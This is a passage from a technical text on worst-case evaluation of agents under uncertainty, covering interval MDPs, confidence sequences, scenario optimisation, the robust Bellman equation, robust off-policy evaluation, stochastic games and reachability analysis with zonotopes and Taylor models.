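Meggendorfer and colleagues note that some intervals are unnecessary. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one interval, since the second probability is 1 minus the first. Transitions that cannot affect the result also need no interval, which leaves a larger error allowance for the rest. In their experiments, omitting unnecessary intervals and using better ones together reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

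Evaluators can also pool data from transitions that have the same probability. Suppose the agent migrates customer records and then invoices, with 240 attempts at each, and the engineers know that each outcome has the same probability in both migrations. If the evaluator treats the migrations separately, there are six Hoeffding intervals, three for each migration, with a half-width of about 0.107. Pooling gives three intervals based on 480 attempts, with a half-width of about 0.071. Pooling is justified only if the probabilities are exactly equal. A shared cause does not guarantee this, because a busy server, for example, may affect both migrations but slow one of them more.

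Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for probabilities that are related but unequal. The evaluator writes each probability as a formula in shared parameters and keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the learned intervals. In the server example from the previous section, the probability of finishing is 0.8 − 0.2θ and the probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.1θ, where θ is the load. The interval learned from 1,000 attempts has a lower limit of 0.651 for finishing, so θ is at most about 0.745. The probability of failure is therefore at most about 0.124, well below the limit of 0.149 from its own interval. This raises the worst-case success rate from 0.81 to 0.84 without any new data.

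In larger models the gain can be much greater. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable channels, using 100,000 sampled runs and 99.9% coverage. In the smallest version, pooled intervals alone placed the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.797. Tightening the intervals with the shared formulas narrowed this range to 0.488 to 0.515 and increased the computation time from 92 to 115 seconds. To keep the computation manageable, they used simpler sets that contain the exact one.

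Occasionally no parameter value fits all the intervals, so the set is empty. If the formulas are right and the set has 95% coverage, this happens at most 5% of the time, so an empty set is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Using each interval separately would never have revealed the conflict. The evaluator can use the separate intervals instead, but should also find out why the formulas failed.

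### Updating intervals as data arrive

Evaluators often test for a while, look at the interval, and continue if it is too wide. The error guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval does not hold under this procedure. A 95% interval misses the true probability at most 5% of the time if the number of attempts is chosen in advance, but an evaluator who checks repeatedly has many chances to stop when the interval is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some true probabilities, the intervals from standard methods, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, are certain to miss at some point if testing continues forever. They found this error in six earlier methods for learning interval MDPs, and it invalidates those methods' proofs.

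One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the checks as well. If the i-th check uses a fraction 6/(π²i²) of the total, the fractions never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. With a total allowance of 5%, the first check gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. But this method doesn't account for the overlap between checks, since the first 200 attempts include the first 100.

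A confidence sequence takes account of that overlap. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − d. The evaluator can construct one by testing every candidate probability as the data come in. Before each attempt, the evaluator uses the earlier attempts to estimate the probability of each outcome. After the attempt, the evaluator divides the estimated probability of the observed outcome by the probability the candidate gives it. The evaluator multiplies these ratios together over the attempts and rejects the candidate once the product exceeds 1/d. The chance of ever rejecting the true probability is at most d, so the evaluator can stop at any time and use the candidates that remain.

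Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, an older method that used Hoeffding's inequality and checked at widely spaced points. They scored each method by how many times more samples it needed than the best method on each model. The older method scored 50 and their best method scored 1.3, but a conventional method with exact intervals and a better checking schedule scored 5.9. Evaluators can therefore get much of the improvement while keeping the conventional approach.

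Other methods start with a prior interval and move its ends towards the observed share. Suppose an engineer puts the failure probability between 0.05 and 0.15 and gives this judgement the weight of 100 attempts. After the 240 real attempts, with 24 failures, the limits become

(100 × 0.05 + 24)/340 ≈ 0.085 and (100 × 0.15 + 24)/340 ≈ 0.115.

This is much narrower than the exact interval of 0.06 to 0.16, but it has no stated coverage. If the engineer had trusted the judgement less and given it a weight of only 10, the interval would be even narrower, from 0.098 to 0.102. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this approach with single best guesses and with confidence intervals. All three approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, but only confidence intervals give a guarantee from a finite sample.

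### Guarantees for environments the agent has not met

A thousand attempts on one server give precise odds for that server but don't show how much servers differ, so the evaluator has to sample servers too. Scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions from sampled conditions, provides a guarantee for such samples. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 environments at random, finds the agent's exact value in each, and reports the lowest. If more than about 1.5% of all environments gave a lower value than the one reported, the chance of drawing 300 without including any of them would be less than 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 99% confidence that a new environment has at most about a 1.5% chance of giving a lower value. Reducing that limit to 1% at the same confidence would take 459 environments.

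The evaluator usually doesn't know the exact value in each environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024; TACAS 2025) extends the method to this case. The transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the strength of the wind, whose distribution is also unknown. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker divide the sampled environments into a training set, used to produce the policy, and a verification set, used to evaluate it. An evaluator with a finished agent needs only the verification set, provided that the designers did not use those environments. The evaluation then has three steps.

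1. In each environment, run the agent many times and learn an interval MDP that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − γ.
2. Compute the policy's worst-case value in each interval MDP and take the lowest as the guaranteed value.
3. Calculate a risk bound ε such that, with confidence 1 − η, a new environment has at most probability ε of giving a value below the guaranteed one.

The third step is the difficult one because some of the interval MDPs may be wrong. With γ = 0.0001 and 300 environments, the chance that all of them are right is only about 97%, which is too low for a final confidence of 99%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong ones and accept a larger risk bound. For these numbers, they report a bound of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% when the values are known exactly.

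They tested the method on six benchmarks, with up to a million runs in each environment, and then checked each policy in 1,000 new environments. In four of the benchmarks, a higher value is better:

| Benchmark | Lowest true value in the sample | Guaranteed value | Risk bound | Share of new environments below the guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaching a target safely | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
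| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with unreliable communication | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game (expected coins) | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The guaranteed values are close to the true ones because there were so many runs in each environment. More runs per environment would bring them closer still, but would not reduce the risk bound, which depends on the number of environments. Verification on the Firewire benchmark, a model of a communication protocol, used only 150 environments, and the bound was 5.5%.

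If a few unusual environments determine the lowest value, the evaluator can discard them and accept a higher risk. For the drone, discarding the five worst raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and 2.3% of new environments fell below the new guaranteed value. Discarding ten raised these figures to 7.5% and 5.7%. The evaluator should choose the number to discard, like the error allowance, before seeing the results.

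A guarantee can be correct even if the agent is useless. When Schnitzer and colleagues trained a policy for the vehicle with a different learning method, its lowest success probability was 0.0002, which their evaluation method correctly guaranteed. The risk bound also doesn't limit how badly the agent performs in the remaining 2.7% of environments, where it might fail every time. And the bound applies only if the evaluator draws the environments independently from the distribution that the agent will face, so a sample of 300 servers from one data centre would not support a guarantee for customers elsewhere.

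### When an engineer's bound is better

Sometimes an engineer can state a limit that would take too many attempts to establish by testing. Suppose the agent's credentials give it read-only access to the backup, so it can destroy the only copy of the records only if the permission system fails. If the engineers have good evidence that this happens in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, their bound is far more useful than a test, because the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to support the same limit. A stated bound is also better when the only logs come from conditions that no longer hold, or when there are hardly any data. With ten attempts, the Hoeffding half-width in the retry example is 0.49, so the interval rules out almost nothing.

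Such a bound is trustworthy when it follows from a mechanism that others can inspect, such as a permission, a physical limit or a cap on retries in the code. An engineer's impression that failures are rare is weaker evidence than a few hundred logged attempts. If the effect of temperature on some transitions is known exactly, Schnitzer and colleagues give those transitions a single value and reserve the error allowance for the others.

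An evaluator with both kinds of limit can use the range where they overlap. The coverage of that range depends on the engineer being right, and the evaluator should report this condition with the result. The data may also contradict the engineer. For example, the 24 failures in 240 attempts would count against a claim that at most 5% of migration attempts do permanent damage, since the exact interval begins at about 5.9%. With the Hoeffding interval, which runs from 0% to 20%, the evaluator would not have detected the error.

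## Computing an agent's worst case in a finite model

Once the evaluator has fixed the policy and estimated the range, they can calculate the lowest result the range allows. For a finite model with independent ranges, they assign each state a value equal to the worst-case result of a run that starts there, and calculate these values in repeated rounds.

1. Give every state a starting value, usually zero.
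2. For each state and each action the policy may take there, find the distribution in the range that gives the lowest average value for the next state.
3. Add the reward for the action to that average, after discounting it. If the policy randomises, weight the results by its action probabilities. The total is the state's new value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values settle.

### The robust Bellman equation

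The settled values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = sum over actions a of π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward, and 𝒫(s, a) is the range of distributions over the next state s′. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the best-guess distribution instead of taking the minimum over 𝒫(s, a). To calculate a success probability, the evaluator drops the rewards, sets γ to 1, and fixes the value at 1 for the goal and 0 for permanent failure.

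The worst-case value is a minimum over complete models, but this equation minimises over one state and action at a time. This depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the uncertain probabilities of different states, or of different state-action pairs, can vary independently. Under this assumption, the worst choices for each state together form a model in the uncertainty set. If the probabilities are linked, the combined model may lie outside the set. The calculated value may then be too low, and finding the exact value can be intractable.

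Grand-Clément explains the shortcut from nature's side. Nature faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, in which its actions are the distributions in the range and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. Rectangularity lets nature choose a distribution in one state without restricting its choices elsewhere, just as an agent in an ordinary MDP can choose its actions. The standard methods for MDPs therefore apply, and they show that the same model is worst for every starting state. Nature gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to a state, although it may if the task has a deadline.

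If a policy randomises, its worst-case value also depends on whether the ranges of different actions are independent. In the coin-tossing example from the first section, action A led to the good state with probability p and action B with probability 1 − p, where p lay between 0.4 and 0.8. The coin-tossing policy was worth 2.37 whatever p was. If the evaluator gives A and B separate ranges, the worst case combines a probability of 0.4 for A with 0.2 for B, and the value falls to 1.42. Grand-Clément's form of the equation avoids this loss because it requires independence only between states and minimises over all the actions in a state together.

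### Dividing the probability between successors

The second step in each round is a small optimisation problem. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues give a method that needs only sorting:

1. Sort the possible next states from the lowest current value to the highest.
2. Give each of them its lower bound.
3. Work out how much probability remains, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds.
4. Raise the worst state to its upper bound, then the next worst, and continue until nothing remains.

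The last state to receive extra probability may not reach its upper bound, and all better states stay at their lower bounds. No other distribution in the range has a lower average, because moving probability from a better state to a worse one would break one of the bounds.

In the retry example, the next states in order are "failed", with value 0, "working", with an unknown value v, and "finished", with value 1. Their lower bounds are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.6, so 0.25 remains. Nature uses 0.10 of this to raise failure to its upper limit of 0.15. The other 0.15 goes to retrying, which rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Finishing stays at 0.6. The equation for the working state is then

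v = 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × v + 0.15 × 0,

so v = 0.6/0.75 = 0.80. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case.

| Model | Finishes | Must retry | Fails irreversibly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Best guess | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| Best case | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

If the intervals contain the true odds, the operator can promise that at least 80% of migrations will succeed.

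A retry is worth 0.80 to the agent in the worst case, much closer to the value of finishing than to that of failing, so nature raises the retry probability only after making failure as likely as it can. If nature instead raised the retry probability to its limit of 0.3, the failure probability could be at most 0.1, and the success rate would be at least 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

The worst model depends on which result the evaluator measures. If the operator cares about the average number of attempts, the worst model makes retries as likely as possible, which raises the average from 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts under the best guess to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. No single model gives both the lowest success rate and the most attempts, so the evaluator has to calculate each separately.

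The solution also shows which data to collect next. If further tests lowered the upper limit on failure from 0.15 to 0.10, the worst-case success rate would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. Raising the lower limit on finishing from 0.60 to 0.65 would raise the worst-case rate only to 0.81. Narrowing the retry interval to between 0.2 and 0.3 would change nothing, because the worst-case model would still fall within the allowed ranges.

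### A model with several undecided states

The retry example has only one unknown value. A course on PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, works through a case in which two states depend on each other. A robot tries to reach a goal. From its starting state it can go south, which leads

- straight to the goal with probability 0.39 to 0.41
- to a dead end with probability 0.49 to 0.51
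- to an intermediate state with probability 0.09 to 0.11.

From the intermediate state, it goes south again and reaches either the goal or another dead end, each with probability 0.46 to 0.54.

For an agent that always goes south, the computation starts with a value of zero for both undecided states. In the first round, the intermediate state's value becomes 0.46. The starting state's value becomes 0.39, because the intermediate state is still counted as zero. In the second round, the worst-case probabilities from the starting state are 0.51 for the dead end, 0.10 for the intermediate state and 0.39 for the goal, so the starting state's value becomes 0.10 × 0.46 + 0.39 = 0.436. Both values stay the same in the third round.

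The robot could instead go east from the start, which takes it to the intermediate state with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is. An agent that keeps going east until it reaches the intermediate state has a worst-case value of 0.46. The course reports 0.46 because the exercise is to find the best policy, but an evaluator whose agent goes south should report 0.436. If the model contains both actions, the program searches for the best policy, so the evaluator has to remove the actions that the agent doesn't take.

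### How many rounds are enough

In the retry example, starting from zero gives values of 0.6, 0.75, 0.7875 and 0.797, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining error. Grand-Clément shows that, with a discount factor γ, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error a thousandfold therefore takes at most 66 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 688 when γ is 0.99.

Without discounting, a small change between rounds doesn't prove that the values are nearly right. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0008, fails with probability 0.0002 and otherwise has to be repeated. The true success rate is 0.80, but the first round raises the value from 0 to only 0.0008. A program that stopped when the change fell below 0.001 would report a success rate close to zero. Suilen and colleagues list several corrected versions of the method. One of them, interval iteration,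 computes a second series of values that approaches the true values from above, and stops when the two series are close together.

If the calculation starts from zero and stops early, it can underestimate the result, because the values rise towards the true worst case. This error is at least cautious when the result is a probability of success, but it is unsafe when the result is a probability of damage. In the retry example, the worst-case probability of permanent damage is 0.20, but the first three rounds give 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.197.

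The evaluator can also avoid gradual convergence by alternating between two exact steps. They pick any model in the range and solve its equations for the value of each state. They then let nature choose again based on those values, and repeat both steps until the choice stays the same. Starting from the best guess in the retry example, the working state has a value of 0.875. Nature then chooses 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which gives a value of 0.80. The order of the states doesn't change, so nature would make the same choice again and the calculation is finished. This method, called policy iteration, computes nature's choice fewer times, which helps when that step takes a lot of computation. Suilen and colleagues report that researchers seem to prefer it for finding robust policies, but they know of no extensive experiment that confirms the advantage.

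### Ranges with other shapes

For an L1 ball of radius d, nature adds d/2 to the probability of the worst next state and takes the same amount from the other states, starting with the best. In the retry example with a radius of 0.2, nature moves 0.10 of probability from finishing to failure, which gives the success rate of 0.75 found in the previous section.

The course on PRISM describes a search method for sets based on likelihood, which are related to KL balls. The method repeatedly halves an interval to find a single unknown number, giving an approximate answer to any chosen accuracy. If the range for a state and action is a short list of distributions, the evaluator can try each one.

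Researchers often require ranges to be convex, meaning that a range contains every mixture of any two of its members. Intervals and L1 balls are convex, but a list of separate distributions isn't. Suilen and colleagues classify evaluating a policy as NP-hard for nonconvex ranges, even when the ranges are independent, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Grand-Clément's results for evaluation don't require convexity. These findings are compatible because nature minimises an average, and adding mixtures to a range can't reduce its lowest average, so the equation still gives the right value. The difficulty is in finding the minimum over a range with a complicated shape.

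### When a lower bound is zero

If the lower bound on a transition's probability is zero, nature can remove the transition. The course on PRISM gives the example of a state where each attempt either reaches the goal or leaves the agent where it was. As with the endlessly tossed coin in the previous section, the worst-case probability of eventual success is 1 if the chance of reaching the goal on each attempt has a positive lower bound, and 0 if that bound is zero, because nature can then trap the agent.

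At ε = 0 the Bellman equation reduces to v = v, which every value satisfies. A calculation that starts from 0 therefore stays at 0, which is correct, but one that starts from 1 stays at 1. The course's method for learning intervals from data replaces any lower limit at or below zero with a small positive number. This keeps the calculation well behaved, but it assumes that the agent can't fail forever. An evaluator can avoid depending on that number by measuring the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts. If ε is one in a million, the worst-case chance of success within a thousand attempts is about 0.1%, and if ε is zero, it is 0.

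A lower bound of zero does not always cause problems. With 240 attempts, the Hoeffding interval for permanent damage in the previous section began at zero. Removing that transition would not help nature minimise the success rate, and the upper limit on retries prevents nature from trapping the agent.

### Writing the policy into the model

The calculation requires a policy that depends only on the current state, so if the agent also uses its memory, the evaluator includes the memory in the state. For example, an agent that gives up after three attempts needs separate states for its first, second and third attempts. When the calculation starts from zero, the value after each round is the worst-case chance of finishing within that many attempts, so this agent's worst-case success rate is 0.7875, the value after three rounds above.

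The same method works for an agent that can't see everything if each state combines the true situation with what the agent remembers. Finding the best policy for such an agent can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, but evaluating a given policy with finite memory is still an ordinary calculation on a larger model. If that calculation allows the odds for the same situation to vary with what the agent remembers, the result may be lower than the true worst case.

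A neural network can also serve as the policy. The evaluator doesn't need to understand its weights, only to record what it does in each state:

1. Give the network the observation that belongs to the starting state and record the action, or the probability of each action.
2. Add every next state that the range allows after those actions.
3. Query the network in each new state, and continue until no new states appear.

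The result is a table of states and actions, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. If the network returns sampled actions but not their probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from repeated queries and allow for sampling error. In principle, the procedure also applies to a language model in a small enough environment, a case discussed in a later section.

The number of states limits this approach. Twenty yes-or-no facts can produce about a million combinations, and thirty can produce about a billion. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes about 8 megabytes for twenty facts and 8.6 gigabytes for thirty, before the evaluator stores any transitions or queries the network. Computing time grows with the number of transitions. For a model with a million states, ten next states for each and a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold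 can take about seven billion updates. At 100 million updates a second, this takes a little over a minute, but a model with a thousand times as many states would take most of a day.

If there are too many states to list, the evaluator can group similar ones and put intervals on the transitions between groups. These intervals cover the differences within each group as well as the uncertainty about the environment. The course on PRISM mentions work by Bacci and Parker (2022) that does this for neural policies that randomise. Large groups give wide intervals, so the method splits a group where the network's behaviour varies most.

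### Software

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers, programs that take a model and a precisely stated question and calculate the answer. For the retry example, the evaluator would enter the three states with their intervals and ask for the minimum probability of eventually reaching "finished". According to Suilen and colleagues, both programs can answer basic questions about interval MDPs. PRISM offers somewhat more help with writing such models, while Storm handles models with shared parameters better. They also mention IntervalMDP.jl, a newer package for the Julia programming language.

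Suilen and colleagues describe software support for robust MDPs as still at an early stage and focused on intervals. They want the programs to support L1 balls and more objectives, including discounted rewards. They also call for a standard set of test models, because published run times are hard to compare without one. An evaluator with a large model should therefore first time the program on smaller versions of the model. According to the course on PRISM, a robust calculation should take little more computation than an ordinary one when the second step is easy to solve, as it is for intervals.

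### Using logs from another policy

Sometimes the only logs come from a different decision maker, such as an older agent or a human operator. In a small finite model, the evaluator can still estimate the intervals from those logs and apply them to the new policy, because the odds of each outcome depend on the state and the action, whoever chose the action. The logs must contain enough attempts at the actions that the new policy takes.

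This fails when there are too many states to count the transitions from each. It also fails when the earlier decision maker used information that the logs leave out. A doctor may give a drug mainly to patients who look ill, for example, and the records will then make the drug seem worse than it is. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, developed a method for these cases. The evaluator chooses a number Λ of at least 1, and nature may multiply or divide the probability of each next state by up to Λ. The lowest average value of the next state is then

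(1/Λ) × ordinary average + (1 − 1/Λ) × average over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes.

If Λ is 2, this is half the ordinary average plus half the average over the worst third of outcomes. In the retry example, the worst third contains all the failures, all the retries and a few of the finishes. The formula gives v = 0.4 + 0.4v, so the worst-case success rate v is about 0.67. Sorting gives the same answer if each interval runs from half to twice the best guess, capped at 1.

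The formula uses only averages under the logged odds, so the evaluator can estimate it without listing every state. Bennett and colleagues combine two estimates. The first is the worst-case value of each state and action, which they learn by regression. The second is how much more often the agent would visit each state in the worst environment than that state appears in the logs. They use these visit weights to correct errors in the estimated values. Small errors in the two estimates then have little effect on the result, because they enter it only as products and squares. With enough data, subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a lower limit that holds about 95% of the time for the chosen Λ.

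The experiment tested the method on a simple simulated control problem with two actions, where the true worst case could be calculated. It used 20,000 transitions drawn from a different policy and was repeated ten times. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate.

| Λ | Values only | Visit weights only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
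| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The combined estimate had the lowest error every time. Its advantage was very large when Λ was 1, which means there is no uncertainty about the environment. At the higher settings, its error was only 9% to 20% below that of the values alone, and these differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions. An error of 0.0087 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.09, which is substantial on the paper's scale of 0 to 1.

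The bounds are "sharp", meaning that no tighter ones are possible from the same observations for the chosen Λ. But the data don't determine Λ, so an evaluator who sets it to 2 without evidence gets precise bounds that may be based on the wrong value. The method also can't account for outcomes that were impossible under the logged conditions, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Finally, the logs must cover the states that the agent would reach in the worst environment. Even the agent's own logs may not do this, since worse odds may take it to states it rarely visited.

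### Agents that run indefinitely

Some agents have no final task. A controller that keeps a server running, for example, might be judged by its long-run average reward, which here is the share of time the server is up. Suppose that in each minute a working server fails with probability 0.05 to 0.15, and a failed server comes back with probability 0.4 to 0.6. In the worst case these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.4, and the server is up for 0.4/(0.15 + 0.4), or about 73% of the time. The midpoints of the ranges give about 83%.

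Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is harder to compute in general. The robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = sum over actions a of π(a|s) × [r(s, a) − g + min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′)],

where g is the unknown worst-case average reward and V(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. Adding 5 to every V(s) leaves the equation true, so the values have no fixed level. With discounting, an error of 5 in every state shrinks in each round. Here it stays at 5.

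Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which is zero when every state has the same error. They prove that this gap shrinks in every round if every model in the range meets two conditions: the agent can get from any state to any other, and its movements are not locked into a cycle of fixed length. The retry example fails the first condition because a run never leaves "finished" or "failed". A lower bound of zero can also violate this condition by removing the only route back from some state.

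Xu and colleagues' method needs only samples from a simulator that follows the best-guess odds. Proofs for earlier methods showed that they eventually converge, but didn't limit the error after a given number of samples. Xu and colleagues prove such a limit for three kinds of range, including L1 and Wasserstein balls. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, about the same as in ordinary estimation.

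### When other agents also act

The outcome of an action may also depend on what other agents do at the same time. An evaluator who knows those agents' policies can model them as part of the environment. In the retry example, another program might make the server busy or idle. If it makes the server busy in a random half of the attempts, the migration agent's success rate is 0.875, using the odds given earlier for each case. If nobody knows what the program will do, the evaluator can assume that it makes the server busy every time, which lowers the rate to 0.80.

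Treating the other agent as hostile adds little difficulty, because it and nature have the same aim. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by He and Parker, uses this fact to merge the two into a single player in games where players act simultaneously and the transition probabilities lie in intervals. The paper also proves that in such two-sided games the value is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities before or after the players move. A program can therefore find the worst probabilities once per round instead of once for every combination of strategies. He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM for games, and report that its performance on large benchmarks was comparable to that of the version with exact probabilities.

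Their method looks for the best strategy against the opponent. When the agent's policy is fixed, only the opponent and nature still make choices, so the problem is again a minimisation like the one at the start of this section. The opponent must choose without seeing the agent's current action, so if the agent randomises, the evaluator averages over the agent's actions before finding the opponent's choice that is worst for the agent. Finding the worst choice for each action before averaging would let the opponent react to an action it can't observe, and the result could be too low.

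Other agents usually have aims of their own, and assuming that they are hostile can make the result needlessly bad. The usual alternative is to assume a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The definition used by He and Parker requires the strategies to remain in equilibrium under every model in the range. Such a set may not exist, even when each model has its own equilibrium, because a change in the odds can give a player a reason to switch. In that case the evaluator can still report the worst case computed for hostile agents, which holds whatever the other agents do.

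## Bounding every path of a continuous system

A car's position and speed can take any value within a range, so an evaluator can't list its states one by one. Disturbances such as wind or sensor error often have known limits but unknown probabilities. The evaluator asks whether any path within those limits leads to an unsafe state, such as a collision. The answer depends on the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, given all allowed starting states and disturbances.

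Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that no finite number of simulations can bound every path, because infinitely many paths begin in a set of starting states. Reachability analysis follows the whole set at once. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so programs compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and may contain others.

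### Following a set of states

Most digital controllers read the state at regular intervals and hold their output until the next reading. The analysis repeats the same steps for each of these control periods.

1. Start with a set that contains every state the system may be in.
2. Enclose all the outputs the controller could give for those states.
3. Enclose all the motion that could follow, under every allowed disturbance. The enclosure has to cover the whole period, since a car could hit something between two readings.
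4. Check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the next starting set.

If the starting set contains every true state, so does the set at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to the next period.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and its controller steers it toward position 0. At position x, in metres, the controller moves it by −0.5x and a disturbance w shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction, so its next position is 0.5x + w. The robot starts somewhere between 1 and 2, and there is a wall at 2.5. After one step it is between 0.4 and 1.1, and after two steps between 0.1 and 0.65, so it never reaches the wall.

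An evaluator who records only separate ranges for the position and the controller's output gets much wider bounds. The output lies between −1 and −0.5, so adding the two ranges and the disturbance puts the next position between −0.1 and 1.6. The upper end combines a start at 2 with the small correction the controller makes only from a start at 1. These errors build up, and the fourth enclosure runs from −3.25 to 3.44, which includes the wall. Using separate intervals for linked probabilities widens the bounds in a finite model in the same way.

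### What an overlap means

If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the whole period of the analysis, because the true states all lie inside the enclosures. An overlap is inconclusive, because the overlapping part may contain states the system can reach or only the excess that the approximation added, as in the robot example. Xie and Alanwar's method therefore returns either "proven" or "unknown", and "unknown" covers both unsafe systems and safe ones with loose enclosures.

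If the requirement is to reach a goal, the enclosure must lie entirely inside the goal region. A partial overlap is again inconclusive.

To prove that a system is unsafe, the evaluator needs a counterexample, which is a starting state and disturbance that lead to failure. Simulation is a good way to find one. The evaluator should still enclose the failing path with reachability analysis, because rounding and step-size errors can make a simulated path differ from the real one.

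When there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, the evaluator can split the starting set into smaller sets and analyse each separately. Smaller sets usually have tighter enclosures. But *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) warns that the number of sets can grow exponentially. With six uncertain quantities, halving each range gives 64 sets, and dividing each range into ten gives a million.

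### Boxes and the wrapping effect

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. A box for 12 variables needs only 24 numbers. However, a box can't represent relationships between variables, and its sides are always parallel to the axes.

Koller and colleagues use a square to show how much this can enlarge the bounds. The square extends 0.71 from its centre in each direction. After a rotation by 45 degrees, its corners point up, down, left and right, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. The smallest upright square around it therefore extends 1 in each direction and is 1.41 times as wide as the original.

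If the system rotates by 45 degrees in every step and the evaluator draws a new upright square around the result each time, the width of the enclosure grows by a factor of 1.41 per step. After eight steps, the true square has made one full turn, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area. This growth, called the wrapping effect, comes entirely from the shape of the enclosure.

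### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids this problem. It consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁ to g_q, called generators, and contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1.

The square in the example has two generators, (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). Rotating the square means rotating each generator, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The new zonotope is exactly the rotated square, so eight rotations add no error. The same is true of any linear motion.

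Zonotopes take more computing resources as the number of generators grows. If independent disturbances act on all 12 variables of a system, each step adds 12 generators, and 50 steps add 600, which take 7,200 numbers to store. Programs limit the number of generators by replacing many with a few that cover them, which enlarges the set. A zonotope is also convex and symmetric about its centre, so it can't match the shape of a set that bends, such as the possible positions of a car after a turn with an uncertain steering angle.

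Zonotopes can also enclose the outputs of a neural network. Each layer first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, a step that zonotopes can represent exactly. Many networks then apply ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to ReLU lies between −1 and 1, Koller and colleagues replace the function with the straight line x/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.5. Every neuron whose input could have either sign adds such an error.

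Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid these errors with hybrid zonotopes, which have additional generators whose β must be exactly −1 or 1, so that each neuron can be on or off. Their method gives exact reachable sets even for networks that remember earlier inputs, provided that a ReLU network also describes the system under control. But 30 undecided neurons allow up to a billion combinations, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of on-off choices and approximate the remaining neurons.

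### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes each variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the error. It can represent curved sets, and it keeps each later state linked to its starting state. In the robot example, it would give the position after one step as 0.5x plus an error of up to 0.1, which is the exact answer.

This accuracy takes more storage and computation. A polynomial of degree 3 in 12 variables can have 455 coefficients, and the model uses one such polynomial for each variable, so it can have 5,460 coefficients in total.

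A Taylor polynomial is also most accurate near the point the program builds it around, and it can fail on a wide set. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is smooth everywhere, but its Taylor series around 0 converges only when x is between −0.2 and 0.2. Xie and Alanwar enclosed this function for x between −1 and 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times too wide, and higher degrees made it worse. An enclosure based on Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval instead of one point, was 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range. The choice between them makes no difference when the system's equations are polynomials, because the program has nothing to approximate.

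### The 2026 competition on neural-network controllers

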